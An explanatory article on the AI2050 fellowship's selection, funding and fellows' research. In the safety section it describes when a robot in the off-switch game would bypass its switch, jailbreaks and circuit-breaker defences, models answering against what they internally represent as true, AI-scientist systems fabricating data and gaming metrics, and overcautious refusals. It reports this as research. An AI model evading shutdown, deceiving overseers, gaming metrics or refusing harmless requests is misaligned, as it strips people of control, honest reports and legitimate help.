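# The AI2050 Early Career Fellowship and its work on AI safety and governance

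## How the fellowship selects researchers and what it gives them

AI2050 is a grant programme for research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial to society by 2050. Through it, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funds established researchers as Senior Fellows and newer ones through the Early Career Fellowship. The Early Career Fellowship has supported 97 people in five cohorts since 2022, most of them postdocs or junior faculty. Some work on AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Others work on governance, which covers the rules, institutions, politics and ethics of AI. Many work on neither and instead use AI to look for drugs, model the climate or study the economy.

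Schmidt Futures, an older philanthropic venture of the Schmidts, launched AI2050 in February 2022 with a pledge of $125 million over five years. Its co-chairs are Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google who had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. The idea grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and partly out of an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika edited. Manyika framed the programme around what it calls its motivating question: if AI has greatly benefited society by 2050, how did that happen? Fellows are to work out which problems people must solve, and which opportunities they must take, to get there. Preventing a catastrophe and curing a disease are both good answers, so the programme, which the Schmidts did not set up as a safety fund, pays for work on both.

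In 2024 the couple moved their science philanthropy, including AI2050, into a new organisation, Schmidt Sciences. AI2050 still had the same question, co-chairs and $125 million commitment when Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the second early career cohort that March. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) still lists Schmidt and Manyika as co-chairs.

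### The ten hard problems

Every award is supposed to address at least one of ten "hard problems", which Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, compiled from earlier research and conversations with people in the field. Manyika words the problems as things already achieved by 2050, and lets "solved" include progress fast enough to stay well ahead of a problem that keeps changing. The problems come under four headings: Capabilities (1 to 3), Impact (4 to 6), Responsibility (7 and 8) and Co-evolve (9 and 10). Shortened, they are:

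1. the scientific and technical limits of current AI, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work
2. safety, security, robustness and other shortcomings that cause harm or cost AI the public's trust
3. control of increasingly powerful AI, and its alignment with what people want
4. the use of AI on humanity's largest challenges, in health, climate, basic science and elsewhere
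5. the economic effects of AI
6. access to AI, and a say in its development, for countries and groups that now have little of either
7. responsible research and deployment across different settings and cultures
8. misuse, competition and coordination among countries, companies and other actors
9. the adaptation of human institutions to AI
10. what it means to be human when economic need no longer organises people's lives

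Safety and governance projects fall mostly under problems 2, 3, 8 and 9. Problem 2 covers the faults of current AI systems, especially in uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Manyika's examples include bias, toxic output, factual error, security, privacy, explainability and psychological harm. Methods for stopping a medical model from leaking patient records or for making a chatbot harder to trick both belong under this problem.

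Problem 3 is longer-term and concerns systems that may become hard to control because they are capable. One example is goal misspecification, in which designers give a system an objective that differs from the one they had in mind, and the system pursues it. Manyika also lists goals that drift or become corrupted, systems that rewrite themselves, dangers from connecting AI to tools and physical machinery, and catastrophic risks. The problem also covers constructive work, such as human–machine cooperation and systems that can be proved to benefit people. It overlaps with problem 2, since a study of why a model's safety training fails under attack could fit under either.

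Problem 8 covers most of what people usually mean by international AI governance. Manyika lists the control of frontier systems (the most capable at a given time), autonomous weapons, treaties whose parties can verify compliance, races in which developers give up safety for speed, and the cybersecurity of AI systems. Problem 9 concerns the institutions that would have to carry out such rules, including whether political leaders and regulators understand AI and whether civic bodies and schools can change fast enough to keep up with it.

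At the launch, Schmidt Futures promised to update the list often, but the last update was in June 2023, before the programme announced four of its five cohorts. This has mattered less than it might have, because the entries are so broad. For instance, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) describes a 2026 project on trustworthy communication among AI agents, which needed no new entry because Manyika had already included risks from systems of several interacting AIs. But this breadth also makes the list a weak filter. Problem 4 covers drug discovery and problem 5 covers the future of work, so it is hard to think of a serious AI project that would fit nowhere, and Manyika does not rank the ten problems by priority.

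The public labels on projects can be even broader. Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, the profile of a 2026 fellow who studies how public agencies use AI to allocate scarce resources, lists the "Hard Problem" only as "Responsibility", the heading for both hard problems 7 and 8. Under the same scheme, the label "Capabilities" would cover both work on making models stronger and work on keeping them under control.

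### Closed nomination

Researchers cannot apply for the fellowship. Schmidt Sciences uses closed nomination, in which it invites people to put forward candidates. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the programme generally reserves 15 early career awards a year and gives more when the pool of candidates is extraordinary. It has given more than 15 in every cohort since the first.

Schmidt Sciences wants research that is bold and ambitious, often multidisciplinary, beneficial to society, difficult to fund through ordinary routes, and aimed at one or more of AI2050's hard problems. When it announced the third cohort, Schmidt Sciences (2024) said that it selects Senior Fellows for their existing contributions, while Early Career Fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts.

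Schmidt Sciences' job advertisement *Associate, AI2050* is the most informative public document on what happens after nomination. The associate manages selection and review for both tracks, and works with the director of the organisation's AI institute to assess candidates and their proposals, carry out due diligence and coordinate expert review. Schmidt Sciences does not publish who the experts are, how they score, who the nominators are, how many people they nominate or what share it rejects. In 2022 Schmidt Futures said it would share more about its nomination approach "in the coming months". The programme now tells prospective fellows that the process is closed and that there is no application.

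Schmidt Sciences does not say why it uses nominations instead of an open call, but there are plausible reasons. An open call for about 20 places would lead a large number of researchers to spend weeks on applications, nearly all of them unsuccessful, and the programme would need many more reviewers. Nominators can also put forward people who would never have answered a call for AI proposals. The 2023 cohort drew on philosophy, political science, earth sciences and religion studies as well as computer science. Good nominators should produce that kind of spread, though an open call that reached the right departments might too. And if the programme aims to back work that conventional panels find too risky, it may make sense not to use one.

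One argument against selecting fellows by nomination is that people nominate researchers they have heard of. Thirteen of the 97 Early Career Fellows hold posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or had an offer of one when they joined the fellowship. Schmidt Futures said at the launch that fellows would include people in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. Of the 75 fellows in the first four early career cohorts, three work in India, two work in Singapore, and none works in Africa or Latin America, though the senior track included Kelly Chibale of the University of Cape Town.

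None of this proves favouritism. MIT employs many strong young AI researchers, and an open competition might have produced a similar list. But outsiders can't tell, because they can't compare the people chosen with the people passed over. Conflicts of interest are equally hard to rule out, because one co-chair is a senior executive at a company that builds frontier AI and the reviewers are anonymous.

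Much of the secrecy seems optional. Schmidt Science Fellows, another of the Schmidts' programmes, places people with new doctorates in postdoctoral research. It also relies on nominations, but it publishes a list of the institutions that may nominate, with contact details, and asks each of them to advertise the opportunity to all eligible students. AI2050 might have grounds for keeping individual nominators' names private, since hopeful researchers would lobby them. But publishing the number of nominees would show how selective the fellowship is, and it is harder to see what harm that would do.

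Schmidt Sciences applies its eligibility rule more loosely than the wording suggests. Dan Hendrycks, a 2023 fellow, is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Adam Gleave, a 2025 fellow, is co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, also a nonprofit. Neither job is a postdoc or a tenure-track position. Schmidt Sciences probably treats the academic ranks as a rough guide to career stage. That is probably sensible for safety research, because much of the field's work happens outside universities and a strict rule would exclude it.

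### The money

| Cohort | Announced | Early Career Fellows | Money announced | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 November 2022 | 15 | up to $4 million, this track only | 2 years |
| 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 19 | up to $5.5 million, this track only | 2 years |
| 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 20 | up to $12 million, with 5 Senior Fellows | 2 years |
| 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 21 | over $18 million, with 7 Senior Fellows | 3 years |
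| 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 22 | up to $16 million, with 6 Senior Fellows | 3 years |

Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a maximum award of $300,000 per fellow over two years for the first cohort. Schmidt Sciences kept that maximum for the second cohort, that of 2023, which it did not announce until March 2024. Dividing each cohort's total funding evenly gives about $267,000 per fellow in the first and $289,000 in the second.

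The size of an Early Career award can't be calculated this way for later cohorts, because the announced sums cover both tracks. The 2025 release, which The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) dates to 5 November, gave one figure for 28 Early Career and Senior Fellows. The 2026 announcement, listed under 1 October in Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*, also gave a combined figure. The University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* (2026) reported the same day that the 22 Early Career and six Senior Fellows were eligible for up to $16 million over three years. Dividing that by 28 gives $571,000, which is almost certainly too high for an Early Career award, since Senior Fellows get more. One of the six, the philosopher David Danks, receives $1 million over three years,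 according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026).

Schmidt Sciences has not announced the size of its early career awards since the 2023 cohort. If all six Senior Fellows of 2026 receive what Danks does, roughly $10 million remains for 22 early career fellows. That is about $455,000 each over three years, or close to $150,000 a year. The old maximum of $300,000 over two years also came to $150,000 a year, so the added third year would have left the annual value about the same. The same assumption gives about $175,000 a year for the 2025 cohort. These averages rest on a guess about the other senior awards and could be far off for any particular fellow.

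Schmidt Sciences used to offer two years of support for a project, and since the 2025 cohort it has offered three years. The extra year may matter more than a larger annual sum to someone with a new laboratory, because a doctoral student takes more than two years to train.

The announced awards add up to about $62.5 million, half of the $125 million originally pledged. This counts the early career sums for 2022 and 2023, the three joint totals since, and the $7 million that Schmidt Futures (2023) allocated to seven Senior Fellows. The true total is higher, because this leaves out the first five Senior Fellows, whose award amounts the launch announcement did not give, as well as any extra grants and the cost of running the programme. But nearly all the figures are maximums, and Schmidt Sciences does not publish what it has actually paid. The pledge's five years end in early 2027, before the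 three-year awards made in 2026 finish.

### Other support and the publication rule

Fellows meet once a year to present their findings to one another, and they can get additional money for joint projects. Since at least 2025 the programme has also offered funding for what The American Bazaar, drawing on that year's release, calls exceptional computational needs. This could greatly help safety researchers at universities, where training or even closely studying a large model can cost more than a junior grant covers. These supplements may raise a fellow's budget well above the basic award, but Schmidt Sciences does not publish their size or who receives them. It also offers fellows introductions to people who might use their research.

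In return, fellows must make their work public. Schmidt Sciences describes everything AI2050 supports as open-source and published, so that society can benefit. This rule causes no difficulty for most of the ten problems. It is harder to apply to safety research, because a paper on how to break a model's safeguards is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and Manyika's list includes information hazards among the harms to solve. The programme's public terms make no exception for such findings.

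## What the technical safety fellows worked on and found

Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022 cohort), Jacob Steinhardt (2023) and Dan Hendrycks (2023) received awards for work on hard problem 3, the control and alignment of increasingly powerful AI. Hadfield-Menell studies what goes wrong when designers give a system a slightly mistaken goal. Steinhardt uses language models to look for faults in other models, and Hendrycks tries to find and change the internal states behind a model's behaviour. All three had begun this research before the programme announced their awards, so the date of a paper matters when judging whether the fellowship supported it.

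### Hadfield-Menell: mistaken goals and the off switch

In a 2024 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield-Menell, an assistant professor at MIT, gives an example of a mistaken goal. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible dumps dirt back on the clean floor and sucks it up again. The owner would probably be better off with no robot. Hadfield-Menell's baseline for safety is that even if designers get the goal wrong, the result should be no worse than having no robot.

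Goals that concern people can fail in the same way. If psychological pressure gets a system closer to its target and carries no penalty, Hadfield-Menell expects the system to manipulate people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), an earlier paper of his, gives the everyday example of recommendation algorithms that optimise for clicks and so spread clickbait and misinformation. It proposes continually adjusting a system's incentives as its behaviour and the world change, because nobody can write down in advance everything people care about.

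Much of this research uses assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and a robot share a score based on how well things turn out for the person. The robot starts out unsure what the person wants and has to learn it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used one of these models to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

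Suppose the robot's proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person can tell which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the person errs at rate *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, or 5 when the person is wrong one time in ten. At *e* = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that rate the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

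The error rate at which deferring stops being better depends on how unsure the robot is. If it gives the action a 90% chance of being good, acting yields 8 and deferring yields 9 − 10*e*, so the threshold is an error rate of 0.1. If the robot is certain that the action is good, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10 − 10*e*, so any chance of human error makes it bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main finding was that a robot uncertain of its objective has a reason to leave its off switch alone, and can still have that reason even if the person makes a fair number of mistakes. They proved that a robot certain of its objective will leave the switch alone only if it believes the person never makes a mistake. The introduction to the 2024 interview wrongly applies this condition to all robots.

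The paper models human error more realistically than a fixed rate does, by making mistakes commonest when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions carry information. The second is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. If the person's decisions carry no information, π′ is zero and no amount of uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original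 assumptions are typically unrealistic.

Designers can't make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Robots also shouldn't all defer to everyone: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also point out a more serious gap, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Real AI systems have many such sources, so the theorem is better as an explanation of why uncertainty helps than as a guarantee about any actual machine.

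Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed to use his fellowship to build systems that manage uncertainty about their rewards and adjust the range of possible goals they account for based on how much power they have over the world, according to Schmidt Sciences' page about him. The range matters because uncertainty about which of several goals is right helps little if the right one isn't included. The project also uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its attempts, to model situations where an AI could manipulate people.

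Schmidt Sciences lists only the interview as a product of this project, though Hadfield-Menell may well have published relevant papers during the award. In the interview, he mentions studies in preparation that involve human subjects and recommendation systems. The off-switch paper and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* predate AI2050. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

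### Steinhardt: language models that look for failures

Before releasing an AI system, developers can test only for the failures they think of. Steinhardt, an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to rely more on language models to identify possible failures. He describes one method in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* on this project. Researchers first search a large set of examples for pairs that a model represents almost identically although they differ in meaning, such as a man proposing to a woman and a woman proposing to a man. They then ask a language model to find patterns in the pairs. Its suggestions are often wrong, so the researchers test each one on new cases.

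In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built a system on this plan, called MultiMon. They used it to look for failures in CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers, which many image generators used to process a user's request. If CLIP produces nearly the same numbers for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", the generator receives nearly the same input for both requests, and at least one of the pictures is likely to be wrong.

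MultiMon compared every pair of sentences in a collection. Among the pairs that a second language model rated as different in meaning, it kept the 150 that CLIP rated most alike. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, looked for patterns in those pairs. Across two collections it proposed 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring negation, confusing quantities and losing track of who does what to whom. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs to fit each description. For 12 of the 14 kinds, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs.

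GPT-4's training data might have described CLIP's weaknesses, so Tong and colleagues checked whether language models could name the failures without seeing the pairs. The models named only 2 of the 14. The researchers also gave four image generators 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 pairs from a version of MultiMon that started from random sentences. Two of them labelled the pictures without knowing which system had produced the pairs. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of the others.

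The image generators in that experiment are now old, so the 14 failures are mostly of historical interest. The method has aged better because it needs only a language model to propose explanations and a way to compare a model's representations, and language models have improved greatly since. The paper appeared in June 2023, nine months before Schmidt Sciences announced Steinhardt's cohort. Its acknowledgements list a different fellowship, which supported Jones, but not AI2050.

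### Transluce

In October 2024 Steinhardt and colleagues launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for understanding AI systems, with Steinhardt as chief executive. That December, Schmidt Sciences cited the laboratory's founding as an example of what early career fellows had achieved.

One of Transluce's first releases, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), applied the same propose-and-test approach to the inside of a model. It described all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. A neuron is a small unit in the network that responds more strongly to some text than to other text. For each neuron, the researchers collected the passages that triggered the strongest responses and had a language model suggest what those passages had in common. A second model then used each suggestion to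 predict the neuron's response to unseen text. The researchers scored each suggestion by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and kept the highest-scoring of 25.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, these descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert. The expert was one of the researchers, who spent under four minutes on each neuron and tried about three descriptions for each, so 0.55 wasn't the best that people could do. The researchers had also trained the scoring model on machine-written descriptions. With a scorer that lacked this training, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. The automatic method cost less than five cents a neuron, or about $21,000 for the whole model, which would be too little to pay people to label so many neurons.

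A good score doesn't mean people understand the model. Choi and colleagues note that the descriptions mostly cover a neuron's strongest responses, and that they identify what information is present without explaining how the model uses it. Steinhardt told Schmidt Sciences that small specialised models can explain much larger ones, which would be valuable if true of the most advanced systems. This work doesn't settle whether they can, because its small explainer model was the same size as the model it explained. The acknowledgements name no funder.

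Transluce has since built Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and begun to evaluate frontier developers directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week assessment at OpenAI from early December. Transluce staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well). They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to those models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as the other three assessors.

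Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily.

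Transluce does not claim to have employee-level access either. It hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027 and has promised to report which requests OpenAI refuses. The ban on publishing about internal models looks like the most serious restriction, because those are the systems outsiders know least about. The pilot has just begun and has no findings yet. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention AI2050.

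### Hendrycks: reading and changing internal states

Developers usually make a language model safer by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Hendrycks's AI2050 project is on representation engineering, which works on the model's internal states instead. These states are long lists of numbers that the model produces as it processes text. The idea is that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and that researchers can find, measure and alter it.

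*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), with Hendrycks as senior author, sets out the method. To find the direction for honesty, researchers run a model on matched prompts, some that call for honesty and some that do not. They record the model's internal states, subtract one set from the other and find the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. To read the concept in new text, they measure how far the model's state points in that direction. To control it, they can add the direction to the state, subtract it, or remove the state's component along it.

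Zou and colleagues tested their reading method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model averaged 32.3% accuracy under standard scoring. When the researchers chose the answer that scored highest on the model's internal "truthfulness" direction, the average rose to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples they had used to find the direction. The largest model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%. In a separate experiment, they changed a model's internal states to make it more honest, which raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

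Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often gave answers that differed from what they internally represented as true, and they call this dishonesty. The mismatch is well supported, but calling it dishonesty is more debatable. Asking the models to rate how true each answer was raised the average to 47.2%, so about half the improvement needed no access to their internals. Some of the original failure may have come from the scoring, which selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. The control experiments are stronger evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior, since a direction can correlate with truth without having any such effect. The paper came out in October 2023, five months before Schmidt Sciences announced Hendrycks's fellowship. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, divides it into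 the same two steps of reading and control.

The best-known safety application is "circuit breakers", a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The usual defence is to train a model on many known jailbreaks, which may do little against new ones. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead targeted the harmful output itself. They retrained models to shift their internal states on harmful text towards right angles to the original ones, while keeping those on ordinary text close to the originals. When a retrained model starts to write something harmful, its altered internal states prevent it from continuing coherently.

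The researchers measured how often the models gave harmful answers in ten kinds of test, nine of them attacks. They also used MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, to check whether the models were still useful.

| Model | Average rate of harmful answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against known attacks | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
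| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

These are large gains for a very small loss of ability, and the attacks were not in the training data. The method also cut harmful actions by AI agents by more than 80%. But it made the models somewhat overcautious, with Llama refusing 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce, and they found weaker protection against kinds of harm unlike those in the training set.

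In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* on the project, Hendrycks describes circuit breakers as mechanisms that instantly stop a model when harmful representations appear. This description better fits a variant in the same paper, in which a small classifier monitors the model's internal states and halts the answer. The variant did nearly as well, though the attackers in that test didn't know the classifier was there.

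Outside researchers Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon retested both defended models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and found that the defence could fail completely against an attacker with full access to the model. This threat mainly concerns open models, which anyone can download. So circuit breakers make misuse harder, but developers shouldn't rely on them alone, especially for open models. The acknowledgements in the circuit breakers paper name no funder.

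### Other safety researchers and the 2026 plans

Several other fellows work on making AI systems hard to break or exploit. In the 2022 cohort, Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University studies why models fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops tools that can prove a neural network will behave correctly across a range of inputs. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, a 2023 fellow, works on the privacy and security of machine learning. In the 2024 cohort, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania and Chaowei Xiao, whom Schmidt Sciences lists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, work on the robustness of AI models.

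The 2025 cohort included Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who has studied how even very strong game-playing systems can lose to unusual opponents. It also included Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington, who studies how interacting AI systems learn from one another and from people, and Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, who works on the security of systems that interact.

Schmidt Sciences named the 2026 fellows in October, so it is too early for results, but their plans continue this shift towards agents. Sahar Abdelnabi will study the risk that AI agents working together trust each other too readily, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Abdelnabi plans several layers of defence so that one manipulated agent can't easily corrupt the rest or leak private data. Kohlhaas reports that Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon wants agents to be able to check one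 another's commitments in a way that people can follow.

Andrea Bajcsy, also at Carnegie Mellon, will work on robots whose general-purpose control models are trained on huge, undisclosed datasets and can behave unpredictably in use. Her methods should help these robots predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help when they need it. Maksym Andriushchenko, a co-author of the circuit breakers paper, will study how to measure what AI systems can do. The cohort also includes Florian Tramèr, who specializes in machine learning security.

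## What the governance and ethics fellows worked on and found

Other fellows study who should make decisions about AI, whose values it should follow and how rival countries can keep it safe. Baobao Zhang (2022 cohort) brought members of the public together to discuss AI policy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2023) examines the values that AI systems express, and Jeffrey Ding (2023) examines how China learned to manage other dangerous technologies. Outside their AI2050 projects, Kasirzadeh has also made a broader argument about existential risk, and Ding has made one about competition between great powers.

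### Zhang: a public assembly on high-risk AI

According to Schmidt Sciences, Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, proposed to use the fellowship to hold a deliberative assembly, in which 40 randomly selected members of the US public would learn about high-risk AI systems and discuss how to govern them. An assembly gives a small group time to question experts and argue with one another before giving their opinions. An opinion poll records what people think before they have had much reason to consider a subject, and a focus group usually lasts only a few hours.

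In an interview with Schmidt Sciences before the event, Zhang described how the organisers planned to choose the members. They would send a survey to a large random sample of US adults and ask for volunteers. An algorithm would then select members from the volunteers, balancing the aim of giving each person an equal chance with the aim of matching the country in gender, race, region and other traits. These aims conflict when few people from one demographic group volunteer, because each of them then needs a higher chance of selection for that group to be fully represented. The organisers also planned to offer a stipend, loaned laptops, internet access and help with childcare.

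The team ran the assembly with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that the 40 members came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. They met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They considered AI systems that use search and browsing history, health records, images of faces, and administrative data. According to Brookings, the Washington think tank where the team presented the results that December, the members were asked how to assess risk, what counts as harm, and who is responsible for it.

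Members saw benefits in AI that helps with diagnosis or identifies faces, but worried about medical errors, privacy and discrimination. They held users responsible for misusing AI, though more of them thought that developers and the organisations deploying a system should answer for the harm it causes. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable. They also agreed that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct", which means that a developer can't defend a system just by showing that it is accurate.

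Forty people are too few to measure national opinion. Even in a random sample of that size, a 60% majority could reflect national support anywhere from about 45% to 75%, and people who volunteer for days of discussion about AI are probably unusual. Zhang wanted to find out what people conclude once they have learned about AI, which a larger poll wouldn't show. But Zhang's article gives no vote counts and doesn't compare members' views before and after, though it does report that by the end nearly all of them felt able to explain what AI is. The assembly is therefore better evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI policy seriously than it is of what an informed public would want.

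Of the three fellows' work, the assembly has the clearest connection to AI2050, because Zhang proposed it as the fellowship project and held it within a year of the award. The article names the fellowship in Zhang's biography but doesn't say who paid for the event, and the Brookings page doesn't mention AI2050. Zhang urged federal agencies to use assemblies when they write AI rules, and asked the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities to pay for more of them. There is no evidence that they did so, or that any law or company policy drew on the members' conclusions.

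### Kasirzadeh: whose values AI should follow

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, is one of several philosophers in the first two cohorts, along with John Zerilli, Karina Vold and Sina Fazelpour (2022) and Linda Eggert (2023). Her AI2050 project is about value alignment, according to Schmidt Sciences. Technical researchers mostly ask how to make a model follow a given set of values. Kasirzadeh also asks which values it should follow, and how a society whose members disagree should choose them.

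She told Schmidt Sciences about a study with researchers from the AI company Hugging Face and the University of Amsterdam. They tested language models developed in different parts of the world with prompts in several languages on subjects such as immigration, disability rights and LGBTQ+ rights. Qwen, a Chinese model, refused to answer about four times as often as Mistral, a French one. Models gave different answers on whether immigrants should be granted asylum, and a model might accept a statement in English but reject it in Turkish.

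The differences between languages are more revealing than the refusals, because a model that contradicts itself from one language to another isn't applying one consistent set of values. Refusals are harder to interpret, since a company might block a subject because of the law, fear of bad publicity or its own opinions. Kasirzadeh says that refusals depend on developers' decisions as well as the model's implicit values.

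Kasirzadeh and colleagues have also studied "AI scientist" systems, which automate research, and found them inventing datasets, picking out favourable findings and gaming the metrics. The right values are fairly clear in this case, since scientists agree that nobody should make up data. The limits of free speech are more disputed, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still lack robust methods for handling such conflicts in chatbots. Both studies fit the project as Schmidt Sciences describes it, though it isn't clear from the interview whether the award paid for them.

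### Kasirzadeh: two routes to an existential catastrophe

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, Kasirzadeh describes risk governance as a separate part of her research. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive.

In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event does the damage. A well-known example is a superintelligent AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The case for taking the accumulative route seriously has four premises, the first of which Kasirzadeh leaves implicit:

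1. What makes a catastrophe existential is its outcome, however slowly it arrives.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so damage to one spreads to the others.
3. AI can cause many separate harms in these systems, which reinforce one another and make recovery harder.
4. Beyond some threshold, another shock can set off failures that society is unable to reverse.

If these premises hold, AI could destroy civilisation without any system becoming superintelligent or trying to take over. It would also be a mistake to treat surveillance or disinformation as separate from existential risk, as many researchers do.

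Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and people no longer trust governments that watch them constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

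The most serious objection Kasirzadeh considers is that this isn't an existential catastrophe, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and rebuilt. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, so a collapse in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because most of its disruption was temporary. The fourth premise therefore needs more support than Kasirzadeh gives it. Her argument is more convincing in the weaker form she also suggests, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that may not be existential.

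The scenario also doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. An attack that blacks out three continents is not modest, and it might be disastrous even for a healthy society. A more convincing example would show a shock that today's institutions could absorb but those of 2040 could not.

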